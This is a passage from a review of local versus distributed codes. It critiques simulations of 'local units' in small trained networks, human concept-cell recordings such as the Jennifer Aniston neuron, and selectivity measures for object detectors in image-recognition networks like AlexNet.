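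The difference in threshold may explain why the two studies disagree about categories of artificial patterns. A lack of resemblance within categories does not explain the absence of local codes in 2017. In that study's tightest condition, members of a category had an average similarity of 0.8, meaning that two of them had the same value in about 90 per cent of places. In the standard inputs of 2018, two members of a class agree in only 60 per cent. The threshold is not the only difference, since the 2017 networks had more categories to learn and stopped training once their error was small. But without counts at 0.3 and 0.5 for the 2018 networks, nobody can tell whether those networks learned a different kind of code or whether Gale and colleagues counted weaker examples of local codes.

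A low threshold also makes the count depend on when training stops. Gale and colleagues report that selectivity kept rising during training but that the number of selective units did not change once accuracy reached 100 per cent. Elsewhere they say that longer training produces more local codes, most likely because partly selective units pass the threshold. The two statements are compatible if the first refers to units with any gap and the second to units with a gap above 0.05, in which case the published counts depend partly on how long the networks trained.

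### Would an untrained network do the same?

Gale and colleagues calculated the odds of a local unit arising by chance, but they did not report how many their networks contained before training. That would be a fairer comparison because the members of a class share 50 digits. A rough calculation suggests that untrained networks would contain very few local units. Suppose the starting weights are independent random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A hidden unit's average total input then varies between classes with a standard deviation of about 4.7, but the 150 random digits spread the totals within each class with a standard deviation of 10, so the classes overlap heavily. For all 50 members of one class to score above the other 450 inputs, the class average would need to be some 50 points higher than the rest, which is more than ten times the typical difference. Training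 must therefore have produced nearly all the local units, although the published probability is not the right argument for this.

### What raised and lowered the count

With the standard inputs, hidden layers of about 1,000 units had the most local units, and layers of about 500 had the highest percentage. Layers of either size had roughly 20 local units, or two per class if they were evenly spread.

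Gale and colleagues suggest that local codes take more effort to learn but use a network's capacity more efficiently, so a very large layer doesn't need them. This is hard to believe for such a small task. Ten classes need only ten local units, or four on-off units with a distributed code, so a layer of 500 has plenty of room for either. A simpler possibility is that each unit in a larger layer contributes less to the answer. Training would then change its weights less, and fewer units would develop a gap of 0.05.

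The shared block had a much clearer effect. Gale and colleagues changed a fixed proportion of its ones to zeros, choosing different ones for each input. In the short example, changing one digit in four might turn 0100 1111 0010 into 0100 1011 0010. For layers of 500 units, they fitted the number of local codes with the curve

number = 20.62 − 30.65√P,

where P is the proportion changed. At P = 0.1 the curve gives 11, so nearly half the local units had gone when only five of the 50 digits were missing. They had all gone at about 0.4.

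The networks learned fewer local units as the short-cut became less reliable, even though they could still have had detectors for every class. With a tenth of the block missing, a unit that added up the block would still get 45 for every member of the class and at most about 26 for anything else. With 40 per cent missing it would get 30, which is just enough. This is the best result in the study because it connects local codes to a specific property of the inputs that the experimenters controlled.

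In 1986, Hinton and colleagues thought local codes would be most useful for arbitrary pairs and less useful for tasks with regularities. In these simulations, by contrast, local codes depended on a regularity, and Vankov and Bowers found none for arbitrary pairs. The logic network and the face photographs also fit this pattern, since a single input digit identified "not both" and the photographs of each person resembled one another.

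Reducing the number of random ones had a similar effect to keeping the block intact. With 50 random ones instead of 150, two members of the same class differ in 89 places on average, while two inputs from different classes differ in 168. The differences within classes no longer overlap with those between classes, and the networks learned many more local codes.

The networks also learned more local codes when there were fewer examples in each class. Gale and colleagues suggest that a short-cut is more efficient when there are fewer examples to learn, but the strict local criterion is also easier to meet with a small set. A unit that confuses one input in a thousand will probably pass with 100 inputs and fail with several thousand. They could have separated the two explanations by testing the trained networks on new members of each class. They say they chose simple patterns so that they could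 test the network on all possible ones, but their training set contained only a minute fraction of the inputs their procedure could produce. Testing on new inputs would also help show whether local codes accompany good generalisation or are a symptom of over-training, which they leave open.

Changing the type of hidden unit mattered less. Rectified linear units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise, produced slightly more local codes than sigmoid units. The comparison is loose because a rectified unit's activation has no upper limit, so a gap of 0.05 may mean much less on that scale.

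Gale and colleagues chose distributed outputs to avoid inducing local codes in the hidden layer. When they instead used one output unit per class (a one-hot code, because only one unit is active at a time), they found far fewer local codes in the hidden layer. This is strong evidence that they had not built the local codes in, at least through the outputs. Gale and colleagues think that a network benefits from a small number of local codes and does not need to learn them if its outputs already provide them. However, the one-hot networks had ten output units instead of 50, so the size of the output layer may have contributed to the difference.

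From this, Gale and colleagues predicted where local codes should appear in deep networks that classify images. The early layers should have few because they have not yet extracted what the members of a category share. The last hidden layer should also have few because it is next to the one-hot outputs. Local codes should be most common in the layers between, which researchers could check by recording from these networks. They also mention preliminary results with a small standard dataset of iris flower measurements, where local codes again appeared when the data contained a short-cut.

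### Dropout and noise

Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. Gale and colleagues applied it to the hidden layer and trained more than 200 networks at each dropout rate.

| Hidden units dropped | Networks | Average number of local units | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 220 | 18.4 | 4.6 | 8, 34 |
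| 20% | 310 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 4, 29 |
| 50% | 260 | 20.7 | 5.0 | 7, 41 |
| 70% | 250 | 34.5 | 8.1 | 15, 57 |
| 90% | 250 | 73.8 | 24.5 | 0, 125 |

They summarise this as an increase in local codes with dropout. That is true at the highest rates, but people normally use between 20 and 50 per cent. Compared with no dropout, the average number of local units was about two lower at 20 per cent and about two higher at 50 per cent. With so many networks, neither difference is likely to be due to chance, but both are small compared with the variation between networks trained in the same way. Without dropout, one network had eight local units and another had 34.

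Gale and colleagues explain the increase as protection against noise. They argue that with 20 per cent dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a local code loses nothing 80 per cent of the time and everything the other 20 per cent. But the average loss is 20 per cent for both, so which code does better depends on how much loss the next layer can tolerate. That layer can usually still recognise a pattern over 50 units with ten missing, so the distributed code might cause no errors, while a single local unit would fail one time in five.

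They add that a network could have several local units for the same class. All three of three copies would be missing only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 20 per cent for a single unit. But this improvement comes from having spare units, which a distributed code can have too. The argument therefore supports redundancy and gives little reason to prefer local codes.

There also seem to be too few copies to ensure that one survives dropout at the 90 per cent rate, where local units were most common. If 74 local units are spread evenly over ten classes, each class has seven or eight. All the local units for a given class would then be missing 43 to 48 per cent of the time, so the networks must have relied heavily on other units during training.

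The rise at 70 and 90 per cent dropout is a real finding that still lacks a good explanation. One could defend the argument by saying that a local unit is informative by itself, while heavy dropout removes the partners that a unit in a dense code needs to resolve its ambiguity. But a local unit provides less information on average. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for five of them provides one bit about the class, while a unit that is active for only one provides 0.47 bits, because it is usually silent and its silence rules out only one class in ten. If few units survive, a network should therefore do better with units that each divide the classes in half.

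Other kinds of noise can also make units selective. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* reports that when networks are trained with random noise, their units fire rarely and specialise in the features that vary most in the data. A unit that stays well below its threshold most of the time passes on little noise, which is a clearer advantage than the one Gale and colleagues propose. In networks trained to reconstruct noisy photographs, the units came to resemble the edge-detecting neurons early in the visual system. This supports sparse codes more than local codes for categories.

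Gale and colleagues infer that local codes have a function because the number of local units changes with the shared block, the outputs and the dropout rate. These changes show that the units are not random accidents, but not that the network needs them. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) also used controlled inputs. They tried to give different features the same role in a task while varying other properties, and found that the trained networks still represented some features more prominently than others, depending on factors such as how complex a feature was and how early the network learned it. A unit for a class could likewise stand out because its block was easy to learn, and the network might classify just as well without it. Gale and colleagues could have tested this in their hundreds of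 trained networks by comparing the errors after switching off the local units with those after switching off an equal number of other units.

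## Recordings from single neurons in brains

Researchers can test every unit in a small artificial network on everything the network has learned, but they cannot do this in a brain. The human medial temporal lobe contains about a billion neurons, and an experiment records from a few dozen at a time. The person also knows thousands of things, more than there is time to show. The dispute over local codes in brains is therefore largely about what researchers can infer from a very small sample.

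### Electrodes in epilepsy patients

Most recordings from single human neurons come from people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Surgeons can sometimes cure such a patient by finding and removing the tissue where the seizures start. If external tests don't clearly locate this tissue, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and wait for seizures. In the meantime, neuroscientists can run experiments.

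*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known of these experiments. The eight patients had electrodes in place for seven to ten days. Each electrode ended in nine very thin wires, eight for recording and one for reference. The wires picked up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another, and a program worked out which spikes came from the same neuron.

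The sorting is imperfect. In 21 sessions the researchers obtained 993 separate signals, but only 343 came from single neurons. Each of the others combined the spikes of several neighbouring neurons, so a signal that responds to two people could come from two neurons that respond to one person each.

Doctors chose the electrode positions for medical reasons alone. The recordings came from the hippocampus and three nearby parts of the medial temporal lobe (the amygdala, the entorhinal cortex and the parahippocampal gyrus). These regions receive the results of visual processing, so the recordings provide little evidence about the visual areas themselves, where a theory of recognition would predict grandmother cells.

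### The "Jennifer Aniston" neuron

Testing began with a screening session in which the patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. Every picture appeared six times, for one second each, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a face. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each thing that had produced a response. They counted a response only if there were at least two spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared and the activity exceeded its usual level by more than five standard deviations.

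Of the 993 signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures on average. Fifty-one responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, a property the researchers call invariance. The thing was a person for 38 of them, a landmark for six, an animal for five and a kind of food for two.

The most famous of these neurons was in one patient's left hippocampus. The patient saw 87 pictures, including seven of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, and the neuron responded to all seven. It fired an average of 4.85 spikes between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after one of these pictures appeared. Before the pictures appeared, it averaged only 0.02 spikes in 0.7 seconds.

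Other neurons responded to things that do not look alike. One responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name, but not to pictures of anyone else dressed as Catwoman. Another signal, from a group of neurons, responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched what the patient believed the building to be. Eight of the 132 responsive signals were selective for both a person or object and the matching name.

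Quian Quiroga and colleagues measured invariance by the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the preferred thing produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen picture of anything else. A value of 0.5 means no preference. A value of 1 means that every picture of the preferred thing produces a stronger response than every picture of anything else, which is the strict local criterion. They counted a signal as invariant if its area was larger than those for 99 random sets of pictures.

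The median area for the 51 invariant signals was 0.94, so at least half of them fail the strict criterion. The Jennifer Aniston neuron meets it, with an area of 1.00, but only because the researchers counted photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt among the other pictures. The neuron did not respond to those photographs, so it would fail the criterion if the category included all pictures of Aniston.

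The neuron's response also varied a great deal, averaging 4.85 spikes with a standard deviation of 3.59. The researchers could reduce this variation by showing each picture six times, but a person who glances at a photograph once has to recognise it from a single response. One neuron would be unreliable for this, although a group of similar neurons could average out the variation.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found neurons that code for only one thing. Some of the signals they recorded responded to more than one person or object, and they had tested only a tiny fraction of the things a patient knows. They also thought it suspicious that they had found pictures that triggered responses at all, because if each neuron responded to only one thing out of thousands, about a hundred pictures would rarely include the right one.

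### Faces in the monkey brain

Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys respond much more broadly. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, contrast their graded responses with the selective ones in the medial temporal lobe, which receives signals directly from this area. An estimate from 1995 put the sparseness of responses in a nearby part of the monkey's temporal lobe at about 33 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent in the human recordings. The difference is large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the monkey estimate includes weak responses while the human one counts only responses above a high threshold.

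The best candidate for a grandmother cell in this region comes from a 1992 study by Malcolm Young and Shigeru Yamane. As Plaut and McClelland describe it, one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. They object that the neuron may have responded to a feature that was distinctive among those 27 faces but shared by many other people. They also ask what the other 849 neurons coded for. A defender of local codes would answer that those neurons stood for faces outside the set, but then the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

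The rarity of the neuron is not evidence against local codes. Suppose that each of the 850 neurons represented one thing, and that any familiar thing was equally likely. Finding one neuron that responded to one of 27 faces would then suggest a total of about 23,000 things (27 × 850), which is a plausible number for an animal or person to recognise. The neurons that respond to many faces are harder for a local theory to explain, and Young and Yamane described their findings as a sparse population code.

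Plaut and McClelland find a 2007 study of monkeys by Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues more encouraging. Kiani's team recorded responses in inferior temporal cortex to a wide range of natural and man-made objects. The patterns of response across many neurons fell into clusters, as they do in networks that learn distributed codes. Plaut and McClelland say it might be instructive to check whether the individual neurons were interpretable too, but they doubt the answer would matter much.

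In 2017, Chang and Tsao reported a population code for faces in which a neuron's response stays the same if a face changes only in features the neuron is not tuned to. A great many faces therefore produce the same response in any one neuron, and only the group of neurons can identify a face.

Bowers objects that these faces were unfamiliar to the monkeys, whereas Quian Quiroga's experiment deliberately used familiar people and places. He suggests that visual cortex too may contain neurons for individual familiar things, citing a 1995 study by Nikos Logothetis and two colleagues. He also agrees with Bruno Rossion and Jessica Taubert that a program may be able to read faces from neurons that the brain does not use to recognise them.

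In 2019, Bowers and colleagues asked researchers to test how the brain identifies familiar stimuli. This is a fair request, and monkeys may be better subjects for such tests than people. A laboratory monkey may know only a few dozen individuals, so an experimenter could show it every face it knows. If its visual system had a neuron for each of them, the experimenter would recognize such a neuron as soon as an electrode reached it. A failure to find any would be much harder to explain away than Chang and Tsao's result.

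A team at the Rockefeller University has since looked for a neuron that links the sight of a familiar face to memory. The trade publication BioTechniques reported the work under the title *Gone is the 'Grandmother neuron'*.

### From a share of pictures to a number of things

A typical neuron in the human medial temporal lobe responds to between 50 and 150 things, according to the usual estimate, which comes from Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. They define *a* as the fraction of all the things a person knows that would activate a given neuron. This fraction would be 1 divided by the number of known things for a grandmother cell, and about one half for a fully distributed code.

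They began by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then used Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities in the light of the recordings. If a neuron responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, the probability of each value becomes proportional to

a<sup>s</sup>(1 − a)<sup>S − s</sup>.

A single neuron can't give a useful estimate of *a*. If it responds to one picture out of 100, the most likely value of *a* is 1 per cent, but a perfect grandmother cell would give the same result if its preferred picture were in the set. Waydo and colleagues therefore combined all the neurons in a session. A typical session had 42 signals and 88 pictures, or nearly 3,700 opportunities for a response, so they could detect much smaller values.

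They applied the method to 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The average estimate was 0.54 per cent, or 1.2 per cent when they lowered the threshold for a response from five standard deviations to three. They concluded that the true value was most likely between 0.2 and 1 per cent. A simple calculation from the 2005 data gives a similar figure. About 13 per cent of the signals responded to any picture at all, and those responded to 2.8 per cent of the pictures, which makes 0.37 per cent overall.

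Waydo and colleagues then multiplied the 0.54 per cent by an estimate from earlier research that an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 kinds of object. A neuron would therefore respond to between 54 and 162 kinds, which they round to 50 to 150. By the same reasoning, each object would activate about five million of the billion neurons in the region.

With these numbers, a neuron that responds to a hundred things can look like a grandmother cell. Suppose that a patient knows 20,000 things and that a neuron responds to 0.54 per cent of them, or 108. A researcher shows the patient pictures of 100 different things, chosen at random. The chance that the neuron responds to none of them is 0.9946<sup>100</sup>, or 58 per cent, so the chance that it responds to at least one is 42 per cent.

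| Pictures that activate the neuron | Chance | Share of the cases with any response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | – |
| Exactly one | 32% | 76% |
| Two | 8% | 20% |
| Three or more | 2% | 4% |

In three quarters of the cases with a response, the researcher would see the neuron respond to only one of the 100 things tested, and would have no evidence that 107 others also activate it.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding another thing that activates this neuron, the researcher would need to show about 550 more pictures, which would take about three hours at the pace of the 2005 sessions. If a neuron responded to only two of the 20,000 things, the same chance of finding the second would require some 19,000 pictures and more than 100 hours, so no experiment on patients can distinguish a neuron that responds to only one thing from one that responds to two.

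### Problems with the estimate

The calculation assumes that all the neurons in a session have the same value of *a*, and the data do not fit this assumption well. At 0.54 per cent, about 16 of the 42 signals in a typical session should have responded to at least one picture, but on average only eight did. About 16 pictures produced a response, close to the predicted 18, so the neurons that responded did so to more pictures than expected. Waydo and colleagues say that their model agrees "very well" with the observations, but they base this on how often two neurons responded to the same picture.

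The 2005 screening sessions support the same conclusion. Responsive signals in those sessions responded to 3.1 per cent of about 94 pictures, or roughly three each, whereas the calculation predicts one. Some of these signals combined several neurons, which would raise the number, but neurons probably also differ a great deal in how selective they are.

If so, the figure of 50 to 150 may not describe a typical neuron. For example, if one neuron in ten responded to 5 per cent of all things and the rest responded to 0.04 per cent, the average would still be 0.54 per cent. Out of 20,000 known things, the broadly responsive neurons would respond to 1,000 each and the others to only eight. Electrodes would mostly detect responses from the broadly responsive ones. An estimate of the average is therefore compatible with a large population of much more selective neurons, but it isn't evidence that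 they exist.

Waydo and colleagues think their figure is more likely to be too high than too low. It misses silent neurons, which produce no spikes to record. In the rat hippocampus, a bundle of four wires may have 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers usually identify one to five neurons per electrode. The pictures also showed things familiar to the patients, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar ones. But some of the unresponsive neurons may have nothing to do with representing objects, and leaving out half of them raises the estimate to 0.9 per cent.

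They also suggest an interpretation that would change the conclusion more than any of these corrections. The neurons might signal that something is recent or familiar instead of identifying it. If this memory system keeps track of only a few hundred things at a time, each neuron might respond to just one or a few of them, since 0.54 per cent of 185 things is one thing. Plaut and McClelland's limit of 500 things rules out a local code for everything a person knows, but not for the few hundred things that have recently mattered.

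### Responding to many things and coding for one

Bowers accepted in 2009 that a selective neuron may respond to several things, but he wrote that what matters is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing". In the interactive activation model, for example, the unit for the word BLUE also responds to BLUR but codes only for BLUE.

Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers never defines "codes for". They suggest it most plausibly means that a neuron's own connections hold the knowledge of the thing it codes for, as a word unit's connections do. But local and distributed knowledge can both produce activity in many units at once, so a recording of which neurons are active cannot directly show which kind of knowledge produced the activity.

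This is a serious problem for Bowers, whose case rests on recordings, but it also affects his critics. Plaut and McClelland use the estimate of 50 to 150 to argue that most neurons probably help represent at least hundreds of objects, since areas outside the hippocampus seem to use less sparse codes. The recordings support that conclusion only if a neuron represents everything it responds to, as it does under the 1986 definition of a distributed code.

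In 2017 Marco Gubian, Colin Davis, James Adelman and Bowers tested whether the estimate was compatible with a model that everyone agrees is local. They recorded from the units of Davis's Spatial Coding Model, which has one unit for each of about 30,000 words. According to Bowers, each unit responded to about 50 words when the model was working correctly. The unit for DOG responded most strongly to DOG, but it also responded to LOG, FOG and JOG. A researcher who applied Waydo's reasoning to this model would wrongly conclude that each unit helps to represent 50 words, when it stands for only one.

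The comparison shows that the number of things a neuron responds to cannot rule out a local code. The number is not evidence for one either, because a sparse distributed code could produce the same result. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to look at which things activate a neuron and how strongly. Under a local code, a neuron should respond most strongly to one thing and more weakly to similar things, whereas under a sparse distributed code it could respond equally strongly to several unrelated things.

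The human recordings give mixed evidence on this point. Eight of the 51 invariant signals in 2005 responded to two different people or to a person and an object. In a session the next day, the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A neuron in another patient responded to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda from *Star Wars*. These pairs are related, as a local theory would predict, but Skywalker and Yoda look nothing alike, so the relevant similarity must lie in what the patient knows about them, whereas in the word model it lies in spelling. Almost any neuron would count as local if researchers could choose its category after seeing its responses, for example by saying that the Skywalker neuron represents the Jedi.

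Bowers's reading is also hard to apply to any particular neuron. If a neuron responds to 100 things but codes for only one of them, a random picture that activates it has only about a one in a hundred chance of showing the thing it codes for. The Jennifer Aniston neuron would then most likely code for someone or something else that the patient associated with her. A very strong response to her picture would make it more likely that the neuron codes for her, but nobody knows how strongly it would have responded to the picture that activates it most.

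Even a highly selective neuron fires many of its spikes at other times. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a review, describes a neuron in the hippocampus that responded very selectively to a picture of Stonehenge. It fired 45 per cent of its spikes in the session during that picture, and the rest during 11 other pictures or between trials. Bowers answers that recognition happens only when firing passes a threshold, and a short burst of spikes is indeed easier to detect than the same number spread over half an hour. But the threshold has to work on single occasions and for the whole range of things a person sees, and nobody has tested whether it does for any of these neurons.

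His 2010 reply defends grandmother cells but also gives distributed codes a role. He writes that a neuron for tulips in general could identify a flower as a tulip, which would be a local code. But he adds that the look of that particular tulip might depend on the set of neurons active at all levels of the visual system, which would be a distributed code.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman would prefer to give up the distinctions between distributed, local and grandmother cell codes. They argue that these codes are hard to separate in real data and lie on a single continuum, which researchers should describe with a measure of sparseness. They also expect codes to range from distributed in the first sensory areas to sparse and invariant in higher ones. Sparseness is easier to measure, but it cannot show whether a code is local or distributed, because both kinds can be equally sparse.

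Recordings from the medial temporal lobe may also be irrelevant to the theory. Plaut and McClelland point out that Bowers defends a theory of visual recognition, so neurons in the hippocampus do not bear on it directly. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images but have trouble forming new memories. So whatever the Jennifer Aniston neuron represents, the brain must be able to recognise her using other neurons.

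### Categories in the whole population

Neuroscientists now usually call these human neurons concept cells. Later studies with many more of them have found that their combined activity carries information about broad categories. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 signals from 25 patients looking at ten pictures from each of ten categories. A program trained to recognise the categories from the patterns of activity could also classify pictures left out of its training.

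This rules out a simple local code in which each neuron responds to one thing and not at all to anything else. With such a code, training the program on nine animals would not have helped it with a tenth. The result is compatible with local neurons that also respond weakly to similar things, as Page argued about the monkey data. It is equally compatible with a sparse distributed code.

*Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025) concludes that the hippocampus represents categories with a distributed code. It used recordings of 721 neurons from 24 patients, who had to remember a picture and then pick it out. For each of five categories, a decoding model used a relatively large share of the neurons, but only a few moments of each neuron's activity. However, a model that detects animals could also use a neuron that responds only to one particular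 dog. A code can be distributed for categories and local for the things in them, so the finding does not settle how the hippocampus represents individual people and objects.

### Concept cells in memory

Concept cells may help us remember people, even if they do not help us recognise them. Remembering an event requires linking the people or things involved to the circumstances. In rodents, hippocampal neurons often respond differently to the same thing in different contexts. A neuron that fires for a person in one situation but not in another would be part of a code for combinations of person and situation, and its activity alone would not show whether that person was present.

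Concept cells seem to respond to the same content regardless of context. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) found that context had no detectable effect on 97 per cent of the responsive neurons while patients were learning, or on any of them during recall. Fewer than 1 per cent responded to a combination of content and context. This is a stronger form of invariance than responding to different photographs of the same thing, and it makes the neurons look more like local codes. The study could have missed small effects, though, because these neurons fire few spikes and their responses vary between occasions.

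Separate neurons appear to represent content and context. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in patients who were comparing pictures, where the right comparison depended on the context. One group of neurons represented the content and another the context. According to *A mystery of episodic memory solved* (2026), from the University of Bonn, where the researchers work, the two groups work together to form memories instead of mixing both kinds of information in the same cells. An earlier study, *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (2024), proposes a similar division between neurons for what happened and neurons for where it happened.

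This arrangement resembles the interactive activation model, whose letter units are local for letters and distributed for words. A memory of meeting a friend in a café would be a pattern over neurons for the friend and neurons for the café, all of which would also take part in other memories. If neurons for two people and two places are active at once, their activity does not show who was where, which is the same difficulty as with red triangles and blue squares. Coordination between the two groups of neurons could link each person to the right place, which may be why Bausch and colleagues emphasise it.

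Sleep appears to strengthen the parts of a memory in the same way. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded from 1,433 neurons in patients who had learned a story about particular people or things. The neurons for these concepts became active again during deep sleep, often together, but not in the order of the story's events, so if the brain stores that order, it must do so in some other way.

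Some neurons may respond to one particular memory. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* (2022) looked for them by comparing responses to new and repeated words. If a few neurons respond strongly to a few of the repeated words, the average response will hardly change, but the distribution of spike counts will have a longer tail for repeated words than for new ones. The study found this item-specific signal alongside a more general memory signal.

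*Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) found sparse coding only for items that patients later remembered, and only in hippocampal neurons whose firing had risen from low to high when the item first appeared. Other brain regions showed no such signal. This fits the idea that neurons that happen to be excitable when a memory forms become part of it. But it is one positive result among eight combinations of firing pattern and later memory, so it needs replication.

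The method also provides better evidence of sparseness than of local codes. A long tail means that only a small share of neuron-word pairings produce strong responses. A neuron that represented five words out of hundreds would contribute to the same tail, so the tail does not show that any neuron responds to only one word.

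## Single units in image-recognition networks

Networks that recognise photographs allow a much more thorough search for local codes than brains do, because a researcher can record each unit's response to more than a million pictures. Their task is also closer to ordinary recognition than sorting strings of 500 digits is. Most of the research concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A unit in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so it can respond to a pattern wherever it appears. Later layers are usually fully connected, so each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before it. The output layer is a local code by design, with one unit per category, so the dispute is about the hidden layers.

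### Reports of object detectors

In 2012 Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on ten million unlabelled images from YouTube videos and found a unit that responded to faces. They tried a series of thresholds for each unit and kept the one that best separated faces from other pictures. The best unit classified 81.7 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Always answering "not a face" would have been right 64.8 per cent of the time, because about a third of the pictures showed faces. Le's team also computed the image that would excite the unit most, and it looked like a face, though this doesn't show what else excites the unit.

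*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compared two networks with the same design. One was trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and streets, and the other to recognise 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit, the researchers took the 60 images that activated it most out of about 200,000. To find the region of each image that activated the unit, they covered small patches in about 5,000 positions and recorded how the activation changed. Paid workers then named what the 60 regions had in common and marked any that did not fit. The unit's precision was the share that did fit.

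In the scene network's last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, although the network had not been given object labels. Many of these units responded to narrower categories than their names suggest. Six detected lamps, but each preferred a particular type, and nine detected people of different sizes or doing different things. A unit that prefers one type of lamp would probably fail the strict local criterion for lamps. Precision can't show this, because it doesn't count lamps outside the top 60.

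Zhou and colleagues describe objects as a distributed code for scenes, since an object such as a lamp can appear in many kinds of scene. A lamp unit helps represent a bedroom in the way that a letter unit helps represent a word in the interactive activation model. They also found that the number of units for an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative object (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This fits the theoretical result of Elhage and colleagues that networks tend to dedicate units to the features that matter most for the task.

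In 2017 David Bau and colleagues replaced the human raters with Network Dissection, a method that uses pictures in which people have already marked the objects, parts, materials and colours. A program compares the area that activates a unit with the area that a concept occupies. It divides the number of pixels the two areas share by the total number they cover, and labels the unit a detector if the result exceeds 0.04. Two areas of equal size would need to share only about 8 per cent of their pixels to pass. Chance would produce a lower score, about 0.005 if each area covered 1 per cent of all pixels and the two were unrelated. But passing shows only that a unit is related to a concept, which is a much weaker claim than that its activation reveals whether the concept is present. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*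 (2025) adds that the method gives each unit a single label and was not designed for units that match several concepts.

### Comparing the measures on one network

These measures could give different results for the same unit, and nobody knew how different. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared them on AlexNet, the network whose success on ImageNet is often credited with starting the modern period of neural network research. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They recorded from 5,210 of the 8,448 units in its last three hidden layers, one convolutional (conv5) and two fully connected (fc6 and fc7).

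They used the following measures, among others:

- Precision is the largest share of the 60 images that excite a unit most that come from a single class. This approximates Zhou's method, with ImageNet's labels in place of human raters. The cut-off for an object detector was 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or mean selectivity for short, is (mean A − mean not A) / (mean A + mean not A), where A denotes the unit's activations for one class and "not A" its activations for all other images.
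- Recall at perfect precision is the share of a class that excites the unit more than any image from outside the class does. A unit with a recall of 1 meets the strict local criterion.
- Informedness is recall + specificity − 1 for a given threshold. Recall here means the share of the class above the threshold, and specificity means the share of all other images below it. Gale and colleagues took the class and threshold that gave each unit its highest value. A perfect detector scores 1, and a unit that responds equally often to members and non-members scores 0.

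No unit met the strict local criterion, yet 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested in fc7 had a mean selectivity above 0.9. That measure alone would suggest that two thirds of the layer was extremely selective. Only 14 units in fc7 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08, for a unit in fc7. Monarch butterflies supplied 97 of the 100 images that activated this unit most, but at least one image of something else activated it more than 92 per cent of the Monarchs did.

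Mean selectivity tends to be high because a typical unit does not respond to most images. Suppose a unit has the same activation for half of all Monarchs and 2 per cent of other images, and is silent for the rest. Its mean selectivity is (0.5 − 0.02) / (0.5 + 0.02) = 0.92, although it fails to respond to half the Monarchs and responds to more than 14,000 other images. The measure can also be misleadingly low. A unit with an activation of 0.9 for every Monarch and 0.8 for every other image would meet the strict criterion, but its mean selectivity would be only 0.06.

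The real units show the same problem. Unit 582 in fc6 had a mean selectivity of 0.93, but the 100 images that activated it most came from 100 different classes. Many units were almost as selective for their second-best class as for their best. One unit in fc7 scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but orangutans were the most common class among the images that activated it most. This measure therefore can't be used to identify a local code.

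Martin later compared measures across many smaller networks and found that the common measures tended to score nearly every unit very high or nearly every unit very low. The strict criterion scores nearly every unit very low. It can be used to confirm a local code, but it can't be used to distinguish a fairly good detector from a useless unit.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

The measures can give very different scores for the same unit. Unit 1199 in fc6 received the following scores for its responses to the 1,241 pictures of Monarchs that AlexNet classified correctly.

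| Measure | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 59 of the 60 strongest images are Monarchs |
| Mean selectivity | 0.92 | The average activation for Monarchs is 24 times that for other images |
| Informedness | 0.82 | At the best threshold, recall exceeds the share of other images above it by 82 percentage points |
| Recall at perfect precision | below 0.05 | Fewer than 1 in 20 Monarchs excite the unit more than every other image does |

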